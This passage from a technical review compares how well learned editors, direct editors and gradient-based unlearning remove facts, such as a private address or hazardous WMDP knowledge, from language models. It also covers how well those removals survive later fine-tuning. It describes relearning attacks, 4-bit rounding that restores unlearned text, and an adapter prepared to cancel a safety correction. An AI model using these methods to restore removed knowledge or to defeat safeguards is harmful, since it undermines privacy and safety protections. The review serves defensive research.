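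Interference between edits is also more serious when the purpose is privacy, because a later edit that weakens a removal can expose somebody's address again, while one that weakens an inserted fact makes one answer wrong. RLEdit's reward covers only the k most recent requests, so TamEdit's method of checking the whole sequence at the end would probably suit removal better. TamEdit needs its memory only while training on sample requests, so the company would not have to keep a list of the addresses it had removed.

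## What later training does to an edit

Edited models are usually trained further. Fine-tuning on unrelated data can weaken an edit by accident, while relearning is training meant to reverse it. Researchers have mostly tested whether learned editors' changes survive ordinary fine-tuning, using edits that replace facts rather than removal. Most of the evidence on relearning comes from gradient-based unlearning.

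### Ordinary fine-tuning after fact edits

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared MEND with two direct methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They replaced 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts from zsRE and CounterFact in GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned the edited models, mostly on eight datasets of commonsense questions, by changing all the weights or by training an adapter, either LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of the weights separately. The study covers 254 configurations.

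The table shows success scores on zsRE, in percent, before and after fine-tuning with DoRA, the only fine-tuning method for which the paper lists MEND's scores.

| Base model and number of edits | MEND | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1,000 | 66.6 → 48.9 | 77.9 → 45.2 | 93.1 → 55.1 |
| GPT2-XL, 10,000 | 52.7 → 34.9 | 62.6 → 20.7 | 62.3 → 27.5 |
| GPT-J, 1,000 | 68.3 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 85.3 | 99.3 → 81.7 |
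| GPT-J, 10,000 | 45.3 → 27.6 | 96.6 → 67.8 | 89.8 → 23.6 |
| Llama2-7B, 1,000 | 71.2 → 53.0 | 51.4 → 46.0 | 93.2 → 51.5 |
| Llama2-7B, 10,000 | 53.2 → 35.9 | 48.6 → 48.2 | 84.3 → 45.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, 1,000 | 82.2 → 63.4 | – | – |
| Llama3.1-8B, 10,000 | 62.2 → 44.6 | – | – |

MEND's losses were oddly uniform, at 17 to 19 points in every row, while those of the two direct methods ranged from less than one point to 66. MEND lost about a quarter of its score before fine-tuning with 1,000 edits and about a third with 10,000. It was not consistently more or less durable than the direct methods. With 1,000 edits, it lost a larger share of its score than either did on GPT-J and a smaller share than either did on GPT2-XL.

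The loss may be larger than it looks, because a model can answer some of these questions without any edit. MEND's 10,000 edits on GPT-J scored 27.6% after fine-tuning, and an unedited GPT-J answered 26% to 27% of zsRE questions correctly in two studies from the previous section. The settings differ, but fine-tuning may have erased almost all of those edits.

MEND's CounterFact results can't show whether its edits survive fine-tuning, because its scores were below 1% even before fine-tuning. An unedited Llama2 scored 20% on the same measure, so either the edits or the scoring must have gone wrong.

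Two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figures belong to LoRA and which to DoRA. The two adapters usually gave similar results, but AlphaEdit's 10,000 edits on GPT-J ended at 23.6% with one and 50.0% with the other. The paper's headline figure is that 25.27% of AlphaEdit's successful edits on GPT-J failed after fine-tuning. The score fell by 40 points in the same case, which is possible only if partly right answers get partial credit. A score of 99.07% from 100 edits also suggests partial credit, since all-or-nothing scoring would give a whole number.

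On average, edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit lost 38% of their scores after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, compared with 29% to 30% after adapter training. The loss depended heavily on the model. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, full fine-tuning lowered the score from 96.6% to 89.4% on GPT-J and from 48.6% to 14.0% on Llama2. The loss also depended on the content of the new data, since fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that take several steps to answer, weakened edits more than fine-tuning on the commonsense questions did.

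*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning generally degrades edits to image generators too, though some edits survive better if the fine-tuning uses LoRA.

### Edited facts and facts from pretraining

Fine-tuning can make a model forget anything, so edits are fragile only if they fade faster than other knowledge. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the model had learned in pretraining. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, single-layer fine-tuning, and the learned editor MALMEN. They continued each edit until it succeeded, then fine-tuned the model on web text, other facts, film reviews or instructions. They removed any fine-tuning text that shared a content word with the tested facts.

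GPT-2 XL retained about 80% of the pretrained facts after the edit, and fine-tuning hardly changed that. Fine-tuning generally removed more of the edited facts, and how many depended on the method. The table shows the share of facts that Llama3-8B retained after instruction tuning.

| Editing method | Edited facts (%) | Pretrained facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4 | 83.1 |
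| MALMEN | 81.5 | 81.7 |

This is the best published result for the durability of a learned editor. But the two figures for MALMEN reflect losses that happened at different times. Wen and Zhang point out that the pretrained facts had already dropped to about 80% when the model was edited, while the edited facts started fine-tuning at 100%. Fine-tuning therefore made the model lose nearly a fifth of MALMEN's edits but almost none of the older facts. On GPT-2 XL, MALMEN's edits also faded more than pretrained facts when the new data was other facts in the same format.

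MALMEN's advantage may be due more to the layers it changed than to its trained network. MALMEN changed the last six layers, ROME changed layer 6, and plain fine-tuning changed layer 1. Testing all three methods on the same layers would settle this, but Wen and Zhang didn't do so.

They did find that edits survive better if later training avoids the edited layer. When they fine-tuned only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, facts that ROME had placed in an early layer lasted as well as pretrained ones. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama2. Success on CounterFact fell from 100% to 90.6% after fine-tuning all layers, to 57.8% after fine-tuning only the edited layers, and to 60.3% after fine-tuning only the others. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each. However, in their main results they report 52% to 57% for what appear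 to be the same edits after adapter training on all layers, so the 90.6% may come from a different set-up. In any case, freezing layers can help only an operator who controls the later training.

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the right answer to a question about a pretrained fact. Later training still erased the edited facts faster than the pretrained ones. An edit that removes a capability by making refusal almost certain could therefore still be fragile.

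### What returns when an edit fades

An edit that fades has failed if it was meant to replace an answer, but if it was meant to remove one, it matters whether the old answer comes back. In both studies it often didn't. Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to attribute Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple instead of Microsoft. After two rounds of fine-tuning on web text, the most probable answer was Intel, followed by Nokia. More generally, the model rarely returned to the original answer and tended to name something else of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues replaced Paris with Philadelphia in one of their edits, and after fine-tuning the model answered London.

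If removals behaved the same way, a model that stopped refusing might give an invented address rather than Ms Reyes's real one. But these edits replaced one fact with another, and neither study included training on data chosen to recover the original fact. Gradient-based unlearning has been less durable. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that even harmless retraining brought the forgotten knowledge back in most of the unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 3B.

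### Why relearning is quick

A relearning test is hard to interpret if the new training data contains the removed answers, because the model may learn them again. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, therefore unlearned a whole forget set, retrained the model on 80% of it, and tested the model on the remaining 20%. They chose the split so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. One forget set came from WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. On the cybersecurity questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% originally and 28.7% after unlearning with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set towards a random vector. Relearning raised the score to 54.6%.

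Later training can undo an edit with little data. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used NPO, which has the same forgetting loss as BiasUnlearn, to lower another model's accuracy on biology questions to 26%. One training pass over 20 examples from the forget set raised accuracy to 43%, and one pass over 60 raised it to 63%.

One explanation is that unlearning leaves abilities dormant. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest that it switches off the circuits behind an ability and then can't damage them further. For example, a unit might output ReLU(a) through an outgoing weight of 5. Once unlearning pushes a below zero, the unit outputs zero, so the weight's gradient is also zero and the weight stays at 5. Any later change that makes a positive again restores the unit's full effect. One complication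 for this hypothesis is that an inactive unit also blocks the gradients of relearning, so something else in the network has to change before the unit can become active again.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose that unlearning adds a single inhibiting mechanism that covers the whole forget set. Training on any part of the set then removes the mechanism and releases the rest. To test this, they split the forget set into parts A, B and C and unlearned them in stages:

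1. Unlearn A while retaining B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first stage has to produce a mechanism that suppresses A and leaves the others intact. If someone later retrains the model on C, only the mechanism from the last stage should disappear, and A should stay suppressed.

In a toy classifier with 145 weights, retraining on one half of the forgotten data restored accuracy on the other half to 93% after ordinary unlearning and to 30% after layered unlearning. In a language model unlearned with RMU, retraining on one set of hazardous-knowledge questions (C) raised accuracy on another set (A) to 43% after ordinary unlearning, compared with 26% after layered unlearning. The protection worked in only one direction, since retraining on A brought accuracy on C to 45% with the ordinary method and 50% with the layered one. It was also weaker when the retraining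 used plain text about the subject instead of questions, with accuracy on A reaching 50% after ordinary unlearning and 36% after layered unlearning. The results are consistent with a shared mechanism, but Qian and colleagues did not locate one inside the language model.

A learned editor for removal might be especially prone to this problem, because many similar removals would share one mechanism, the shift towards a refusal that builds up across them. Retraining on a few addresses could then expose all the others.

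### Changes in the dominant directions

Xiao and colleagues explain quick relearning by the geometry of a model's internal representations. Across a forget set, these representations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. Changes in the minor directions were much more likely to survive. Treating the network as approximately linear, they derive that after T steps of relearning

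recovered share in direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance of the representations along direction k and c is a constant. If c · σ_k² · T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning recovers 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training recovers 3%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the mean and the dominant directions from the representations before computing the unlearning loss. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant directions from the gradient. The base method here is MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original directions. The table gives accuracy on the cybersecurity questions.

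| Method | After unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU achieved little alone, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding MCU to CIR shrank the gap between accuracy before and after relearning from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that reduction came from higher accuracy before relearning. Accuracy after relearning fell from 37.2% to 31.6%, which is the fairer measure. A control experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers instead removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions, accuracy after relearning was 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, about the same as without MCU.

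AlphaEdit looks like a counterexample, because its edits faded badly even though it places them in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite those directions because doing so doesn't affect its loss. The two findings may be compatible. An inserted fact depends on a precise pattern of weights, which almost any drift can spoil. Scrambled information stays lost unless later training restores the original pattern, which random drift is unlikely to do. If so, the fading of inserted facts is a poor guide to how long removals that scramble information will last, but a better guide for removals that insert a refusal.

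MEND standardises its inputs, which shrinks whatever most requests have in common, similar to what CIR does. But MEND rescales each input value separately, without identifying the dominant directions. No experiment seems to have tested whether this standardisation makes removals more durable.

### Training that anticipates relearning

MUDMAN, the method of Sondej and colleagues, rehearses relearning while it unlearns. It periodically copies the model and then repeats the following steps:

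1. Train the copy on the forget set, which should reactivate dormant circuits.
2. Compute an unlearning gradient in the copy, where those circuits are now visible.
3. Rescale the gradient to a fixed length, and set to zero every entry whose sign conflicts with the gradient for the retain set.
4. Apply the result to the original model.

The researchers tested MUDMAN on three models with 14 million to about 1 billion weights, removing either Python coding or hazardous biology, and then retrained every model on the forgotten material. MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method that also rehearses relearning, although they had simplified TAR to fit their set-up. Most of the gain came from zeroing the conflicting entries, while rehearsal helped in most but not all experiments. They acknowledge that they did not retrain on one set of facts and test on another, so they can't tell whether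 MUDMAN removes an ability or only makes it harder to recover.

In their search for the best weights to change, they found that unlearning worked best in the first matrix of each feed-forward block. Changes to the second matrix tended to harm general performance and contributed less to forgetting. BiasEdit, a learned editor, changes only the second matrix.

Sharpness-aware unlearning replaces the rehearsal with a single worst-case step. Fan and colleagues minimise

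max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

so the forgetting loss has to stay low even after the most harmful small change δ to the weights. They approximate that change as a step of length ρ along the gradient of L_forget, which avoids running any actual relearning. For the biology questions, the results were as follows.

| | Before relearning (%) | 20 examples (%) | 40 examples (%) | 60 examples (%) |
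|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 |
| Sharpness-aware NPO | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 |

The method slows relearning but doesn't stop it. It also helped when the later training used news articles, school mathematics or film reviews, so a defence against relearning can also protect against ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was 42%, compared with 44% for plain NPO. Xiao and colleagues got less consistent results when they added the technique to other unlearning losses.

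### A proposal for learned editors

Training for a learned editor could also simulate later training of the edited model. RLEdit and TamEdit already check earlier edits after later ones, but no published editor appears to be trained with simulated fine-tuning. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) comes closest, but it instead simulates edits while training the base model, so that later edits work better.

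What follows is therefore a proposal. After the editor has produced the edited weights θ₀ = θ + E(r; φ), the engineers would run k steps of fine-tuning on a copy,

θ_{j+1} = θ_j − η ∇L_tune(θ_j)

and add a third term to the editor's usual loss:

L_request(θ₀) + λ · L_elsewhere(θ, θ₀) + μ · L_request(θ_k)

The last term is high if the fine-tuning has undone the removal. L_tune could be the loss on unrelated text in some rounds and on other people's addresses in others.

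For example, suppose a layer's input is (1, 1) for Ms Reyes's address and (1, 0) for anyone else's. Its single output is the model's margin in favor of refusing, so the model gives the address when the margin is negative. The simulated training uses other people's addresses and continues until their margin returns to −1.

| | Weights | Margin for Ms Reyes | Margin for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
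| Edit adds (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| The same after fine-tuning | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Edit adds (0, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| The same after fine-tuning | (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

Both edits work at first, but only the second survives fine-tuning, and the extra term would train the editor to produce that one. In this small case, a locality term that included other people's addresses would have the same effect. Simulated fine-tuning would be more useful when an edit's weakness doesn't show in the model's outputs, as with a dormant circuit.

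Differentiating through all k steps would take a lot of memory. An approximation that needs less memory would treat the change from θ₀ to θ_k as a constant and pass the gradient at θ_k straight back to the editor, much as MUDMAN applies a gradient from the copy to the original. In the example, this approximation would also increase the first weight, and fine-tuning would then undo that increase, so the locality term would have to limit it.

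The editor might learn to resist only the kinds of training used in its rehearsal. PropMEND was similarly limited on unfamiliar relations, and layered unlearning protected less well against later training on plain text than on questions. A fair test would use different data and more steps than the rehearsal did.

### Relearning tests of removal editors

Only one learned editor trained for removal, *Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), appears to have a published relearning test. It trains a network to predict the full model's gradient from the gradient of a small adapter, averaged over several wordings of a fact. One step along the predicted gradient then removes the fact. To test durability, the paper fine-tunes the edited model on a few paraphrases of the removed fact and checks whether the fact returns. This measures how easily someone can teach the model the fact again,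 but it can't show whether the fact was still in the weights, because the fine-tuning data contains the fact. The network also learns only to match ordinary gradients, so its training doesn't reward durable edits.

UnHype needs no such test, because its base weights stay intact.

The claim that ordinary fine-tuning would weaken a learned editor's removals is inferred from fact replacement. The claim that relearning would quickly reverse them is inferred from gradient-based unlearning, as are the explanations involving dormant circuits, shared mechanisms and dominant directions. The first inference seems fairly safe for editors that insert a refusal, because they use the same kind of update as MEND and MALMEN. The second is plausible because these editors aren't trained to destroy the original information, but an experiment with other people's addresses could test it directly.

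An operator who controls the final model can also run an editor again after each round of fine-tuning. Two systems for restoring refusals work roughly this way. *HyperSafe* generates a new safety network for each fine-tuned model. On models its hypernetwork had not seen in training, this reduced the rate of harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a network that corrects the weights of fine-tuned adapters. With one new adapter, the share of harmful questions the model answered fell from 82.5% to 2.5%, but it was 85% when the researchers prepared the adapter to cancel the correction.

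Repeating a removal takes little time with a fast editor, but the company would have to keep the original requests, including the addresses it had promised to delete. The editor might also work less well on the fine-tuned weights than on those it was trained for. And the company can't repeat the removal on copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

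## How learned editors compare with gradient-based unlearning and direct editing

An operator can also remove Ms Reyes's address without training an editor, either by optimising the base model on a forgetting loss (gradient-based unlearning) or by computing a weight change from a formula (direct editing). Researchers have tested both approaches on removal far more often than they have tested learned editors. The main studies that use direct editing for unlearning leave out learned editors, so nobody can yet rank all three. Whether gradient-based unlearning or direct editing works better depends on the model, the data and the replacement answer.

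### Gradient-based losses

In their survey, Xu and colleagues write the quantity that most gradient-based methods minimise as

λ_f · L_forget(θ) + λ_r · L_retain(θ) + γ · (distance from the original weights)

The methods differ mainly in L_forget. Gradient ascent uses log p, where p is the model's probability for the unwanted text, and usually drops the other two terms. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set. A common variant replaces that loss with the KL divergence from the original model on the same data.

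Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses the forgetting loss already described for BiasUnlearn, with its constant β and original probability p₀. It multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (p/p₀)^β. At the start, p equals p₀ and this factor is 1. If β is 0.1, as in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), and each token of a 20-token answer has become ten times less probable, then p/p₀ is 10⁻²⁰, r is 0.01, and the factor has fallen to about 0.02. SimNPO is a later variant that doesn't need the original model's probability.

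Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal states instead of its output. If h(x) is the state at a chosen layer for text x, and h₀(x) is the same state in the original model, RMU minimises

‖h(x_forget) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

where u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. After training, the later layers receive much the same meaningless vector for every hazardous text. For methods of this kind, *Beyond Forgetting* takes the state at layer 7 and trains only the second feed-forward matrix in layers 5 to 7, for 500 steps of four texts each. RMU needs no questions or answers, only text from the field that the model should forget.

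Gradient-based methods often fail when the form of the question changes. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested unlearning on facts about famous people. Training the model to refuse questions lowered the probability of the right answer by 58% on similar questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent on plain text lowered that probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice answer is a letter such as B, and the training never made that letter less likely.

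### How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute a change

ROME treats the second feed-forward matrix of a layer as a memory. The input to the matrix is a key k that represents a subject, and the output Wk carries facts about it. To replace Ms Reyes's address with a refusal, ROME goes through three steps:

1. Record the key k* at the last token of her name, averaged over several random opening phrases.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model refuse.
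3. Compute the weight change that turns k* into v* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, so it records which directions the model uses most. The change has rank 1, like a single-token gradient.

In the small layer from before, the first input number marks texts about Ms Reyes and the second marks requests for an address. If requests for an address are ten times as common as texts about her, C has 1 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For k* = (1, 1), C⁻¹k* is (1, 0.1). The question about the library's address receives only 9% of the shift, but the question about her article receives 91%. ROME protects what is common in ordinary text, and other facts about an obscure person are not common there.

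MEMIT handles many facts at once. If the columns of K are their keys and the columns of R are the wanted shifts, the change is

S = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

This is MALMEN's least-squares step with C in place of the identity matrix. MEMIT also spreads the shift equally over several layers. With five layers, the first makes a fifth of the shift, the second makes a quarter of what remains, and so on.

AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. It collects keys K₀ from general text, finds the directions in which they barely vary, and builds a matrix P that keeps only those directions, so PK₀ is close to zero. For a first batch of edits the change is

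S = RKᵀP(KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

SK₀ is then also close to zero, so the layer's output for general text stays nearly the same. This protects only the directions that K₀ covers.

Researchers designed all three methods for inserting answers, but *REVS* (2024) adapted MEMIT to make the old answer less likely instead.

Which layers are edited may matter as much as the formula used to edit them. ROME's designers located facts by testing which internal states affect the output. Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) found that fine-tuning only the parts of a model chosen this way often worked no better than fine-tuning all of it. Their edits held up better against multiple-choice questions and relearning when they trained only the layers where the model looks up facts about a subject, before other layers turn those facts into an answer.

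### Direct editors as unlearning methods

*Editing as Unlearning* compared five editors with four gradient-based methods, using refusals as the editors' new answers. The targets were 40 well-known facts that the models had learned in pretraining and 20 answers about invented contracts that they had learned in fine-tuning. The paper's combined score is 1 minus the word overlap with the old answers on the forget set, plus the overlap with the right answers on the retain set. An ideal result scores 2, while a model that has forgotten nothing or everything scores about 1. The table gives combined scores calculated from the paper's figures.

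| Method | Facts, Llama2-7B | Facts, Mistral-7B | Contracts, Llama2-7B | Contracts, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| ROME | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

With Llama2, WISE and AlphaEdit beat all the gradient-based methods on pretrained knowledge. With Mistral, gradient difference did better than both, so the researchers' conclusion that the two editors beat every gradient-based method on pretrained knowledge holds only for Llama2. On the contracts, gradient difference beat both editors with either model. It had an advantage, though, because it trained on a retain set and the editors did not.

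WISE stores its edits in a separate side memory and keeps the original weights, so anyone who has the model can bypass the edits. AlphaEdit changes the original weights, and on Llama2 it was the most robust of the usable methods when researchers reworded the questions about facts. Rewording raised the overlap with the old answers from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit and from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference.

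ROME and MEMIT broke the models because so many separate edits added up to a large change. *Editing as Unlearning* reduces the number of edits by joining five questions into one, which works for removal in particular because many requests can share one refusal. This turned 80 requests into 16 edits and raised the scores of ROME and MEMIT to 1.62 and 1.63, slightly above the 1.60 that gradient difference scored on the same requests.

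### The choice of replacement answer

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains questions about 200 invented authors. Information about them enters a model only through fine-tuning, so researchers can fine-tune the same base model without the data on some authors to get a true retrained reference. TOFU is therefore one of the few language-model benchmarks on which researchers can apply the strict standard for unlearning.

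The benchmark has two summary scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines nine measures of performance on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which compares the model's probabilities for right and wrong answers. It is the p-value of a statistical test that checks whether the truth ratios on the forget set have the same distribution in the edited and the retrained model. A value above 0.05 counts as a pass, which means that the test found no clear difference. This is weaker than showing that the two models are the same.

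Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, removed information about a tenth of the authors from Llama-2-7B. They tried three kinds of replacement answer: the word "dummy", a false answer from the dataset, and an evasive reply that GPT-4 wrote for each question. They tested ROME, WISE and IKE. IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

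| Method and new answer | Model utility | Forget quality | Word overlap with old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.614 | 1 | 0.408 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.153 | 0.121 | 0.041 |
| IKE, "dummy" | 0.338 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.466 |
| IKE, false answer | 0.473 | 0.249 | 0.424 |
| IKE, evasive reply | 0.452 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.383 |
| WISE, false answer | 0.603 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.982 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 1 × 10⁻²² | 0.002 |
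| Gradient difference | 0.589 | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.002 |
| Refusal training | 0.538 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.053 |

Only two combinations passed, and no gradient-based method did. ROME passed, but the edited model lost most of its utility. Its word overlap on the retain set was 0.089, compared with 0.976 for the retrained reference model, so it had also lost information about the authors it should have retained. Even on the forget set, it hardly resembled the reference, with an overlap of 0.041 compared with 0.408. The reference scores that high because a model that has never trained on these authors still writes plausible sentences that share many words with the right answers.

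IKE passed only with false answers, but the metric may partly explain this result. The false answers came from the same TOFU list that the truth ratio uses for its wrong answers, so making one of them more probable directly changes the score. With ROME, false answers had the opposite effect because the model no longer produced any output for many questions. Evasive replies caused the same failure. Installing a single meaningless word 400 times is probably easier than installing 400 different sentences.

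No replacement was best for every method. The score can also favour false answers, even where an operator would prefer a refusal, because a retrained model also guesses. *Editing as Unlearning* tried to improve refusals by having the model write one for each question before the edit. Twenty people then rated the edited models' replies. AlphaEdit's replies, which had sometimes included stray times of day, were rated more trustworthy and more relevant to the question. WISE's replies were also rated more relevant, but slightly less trustworthy.

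### ZeroUnlearn and GROM

Two methods from 2026 adapt direct editing to removal. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, redirect the forgotten questions to a marker that ends the text. They also require the layer's new output to have nothing in common with the old one. If the columns of M are the old outputs for the forget set, the new weights are DW, where D satisfies

MᵀD = 0

This removes those output directions for every input, including unrelated ones. Fifty facts take up at most 50 of the 3,072 directions in Llama-3.2-3B, but 1,000 facts could take up nearly a third. For larger batches, Lin and colleagues therefore use ZeroUnlearn-GD, which finds an additive change by gradient descent instead.

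With 1,000 CounterFact facts, this version lowered the average probability of the old answer from 22.1% to 0%, and from 19.6% to 5.1% on rewordings. Accuracy on neighbouring questions fell from 20.6% to 12.4%. AlphaEdit lowered the old answer's probability less, to 1.4% and 10.2% on rewordings, but accuracy on neighbouring questions fell only to 15.7%. On ZsRE, the new method lowered the old answer's probability only from 33.8% to 25.3%.

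GROM, which Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) introduced, needs no gradients at all. It collects keys X_f from the forget set and X_r from the retain set, chooses the wanted shifts D, and minimises

w_r‖SX_r‖² + w_f‖SX_f − D‖² + μ‖S‖²

The solution is

S = w_f DX_fᵀ(w_r X_rX_rᵀ + w_f X_fX_fᵀ + μI)⁻¹

To remove an answer, GROM shifts the output away from each of its tokens, with a weight of

max(0, 1 − frequency in the retain set / frequency in the forget set)

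This weight protects ordinary vocabulary. But if the retain set also contains addresses, "14" and "Lane" in "14 Mill Lane" could have weights near zero, so GROM might suppress little except "Mill".

Without the retain term, GROM's formula is essentially the same as MALMEN's, but MALMEN gets D from a trained network and GROM gets it from a fixed rule. A learned editor could also supply D for GROM's formula, though apparently nobody has tried this.

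Batorski and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to compare GROM with gradient-based methods and direct editors on 5% of TOFU's authors. The overall score averages utility with three forgetting measures, two of which are shown here.

| Method | 1 − word overlap | 1 − probability | Model utility | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Retrained model | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
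| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ROME | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| GROM | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

GROM has the highest score, well above the retrained model's. This should count against GROM under the strict standard, because a model can raise its score by being further from the old answers than one that never trained on them. NPO came closer than GROM to the retrained model on both forgetting measures in the table. For an operator who only wants the answers gone, GROM still has the best result here, because it suppresses them almost completely and keeps full utility.

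GROM also did well on 50 facts from ZsRE, again with Llama-3.2-3B. It reduced the probability of the old answers from 32.8% to 3.5%, and from 32.2% to 4.2% when the questions were reworded, with almost no loss on unrelated questions. ZeroUnlearn left the probability of the old answers at 27.9%, and ROME left it at 32.8%.

Batorski and colleagues also tested the edited model after compressing it by rounding its weights to 4 bits, or 16 possible values. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.53 and both round to 0.5, compression undoes the change. After SimNPO had unlearned the Harry Potter novels, rounding raised the model's verbatim recall score from 0 to 72.5, compared with 94.5 for the original model after rounding. With GROM, the score rose only from 2.4 to 2.9. Rounding is therefore not an easy way to restore the text after GROM, but relearning could still succeed.

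### Why these studies can't rank learned editors

None of the four comparisons includes a learned editor, so they can't show where MEND, MALMEN or RLEdit would rank. They do show that direct editing can compete with gradient-based unlearning on discrete facts, and that neither is reliably better.

Results on replacement, where RLEdit roughly matched AlphaEdit on two of three models, can't fill the gap because a single editor's scores vary too much between studies. ROME made the models unusable in *Editing as Unlearning* and lowered utility to a quarter of the reference in Hossain and Kagal's experiment. In Batorski and colleagues' test on the same type of model, with half as many authors to remove, utility fell by only five points. In Lin and colleagues' test with 1,000 facts, ROME lowered the probability of the old answers only from 22.1% to 21.9%. Differences in settings evidently outweigh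 differences between methods. Success at replacement also doesn't show that the old answer has gone.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Engineers could train MEND or RLEdit on some of TOFU's fictitious authors, with refusals as the new answers, and then use the trained editor to remove authors it had never seen. They could compare the results with TOFU's existing retrained model. Even the best method might fall short of that model, since the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that no family of methods it reviewed, including localised editing, matches retraining without the forget set.

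### Hazardous knowledge

The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) questions from the relearning experiments cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. There are 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Researchers usually run unlearning on other text rather than on the questions themselves. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), for example, used biology papers and code repositories as forget sets and Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

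A low WMDP score doesn't by itself show that the right knowledge has gone, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also stresses. In Batorski and colleagues' experiments, gradient difference lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the biology questions from 73% to 27%. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 65% to 26%, about the level of guessing. NPO lowered the two scores to 27% and 51%, and GROM to 29% and 55%. GROM took about 12 seconds and the other methods at least 20 minutes, but even GROM lowered MMLU accuracy by ten points. The comparison omits RMU.

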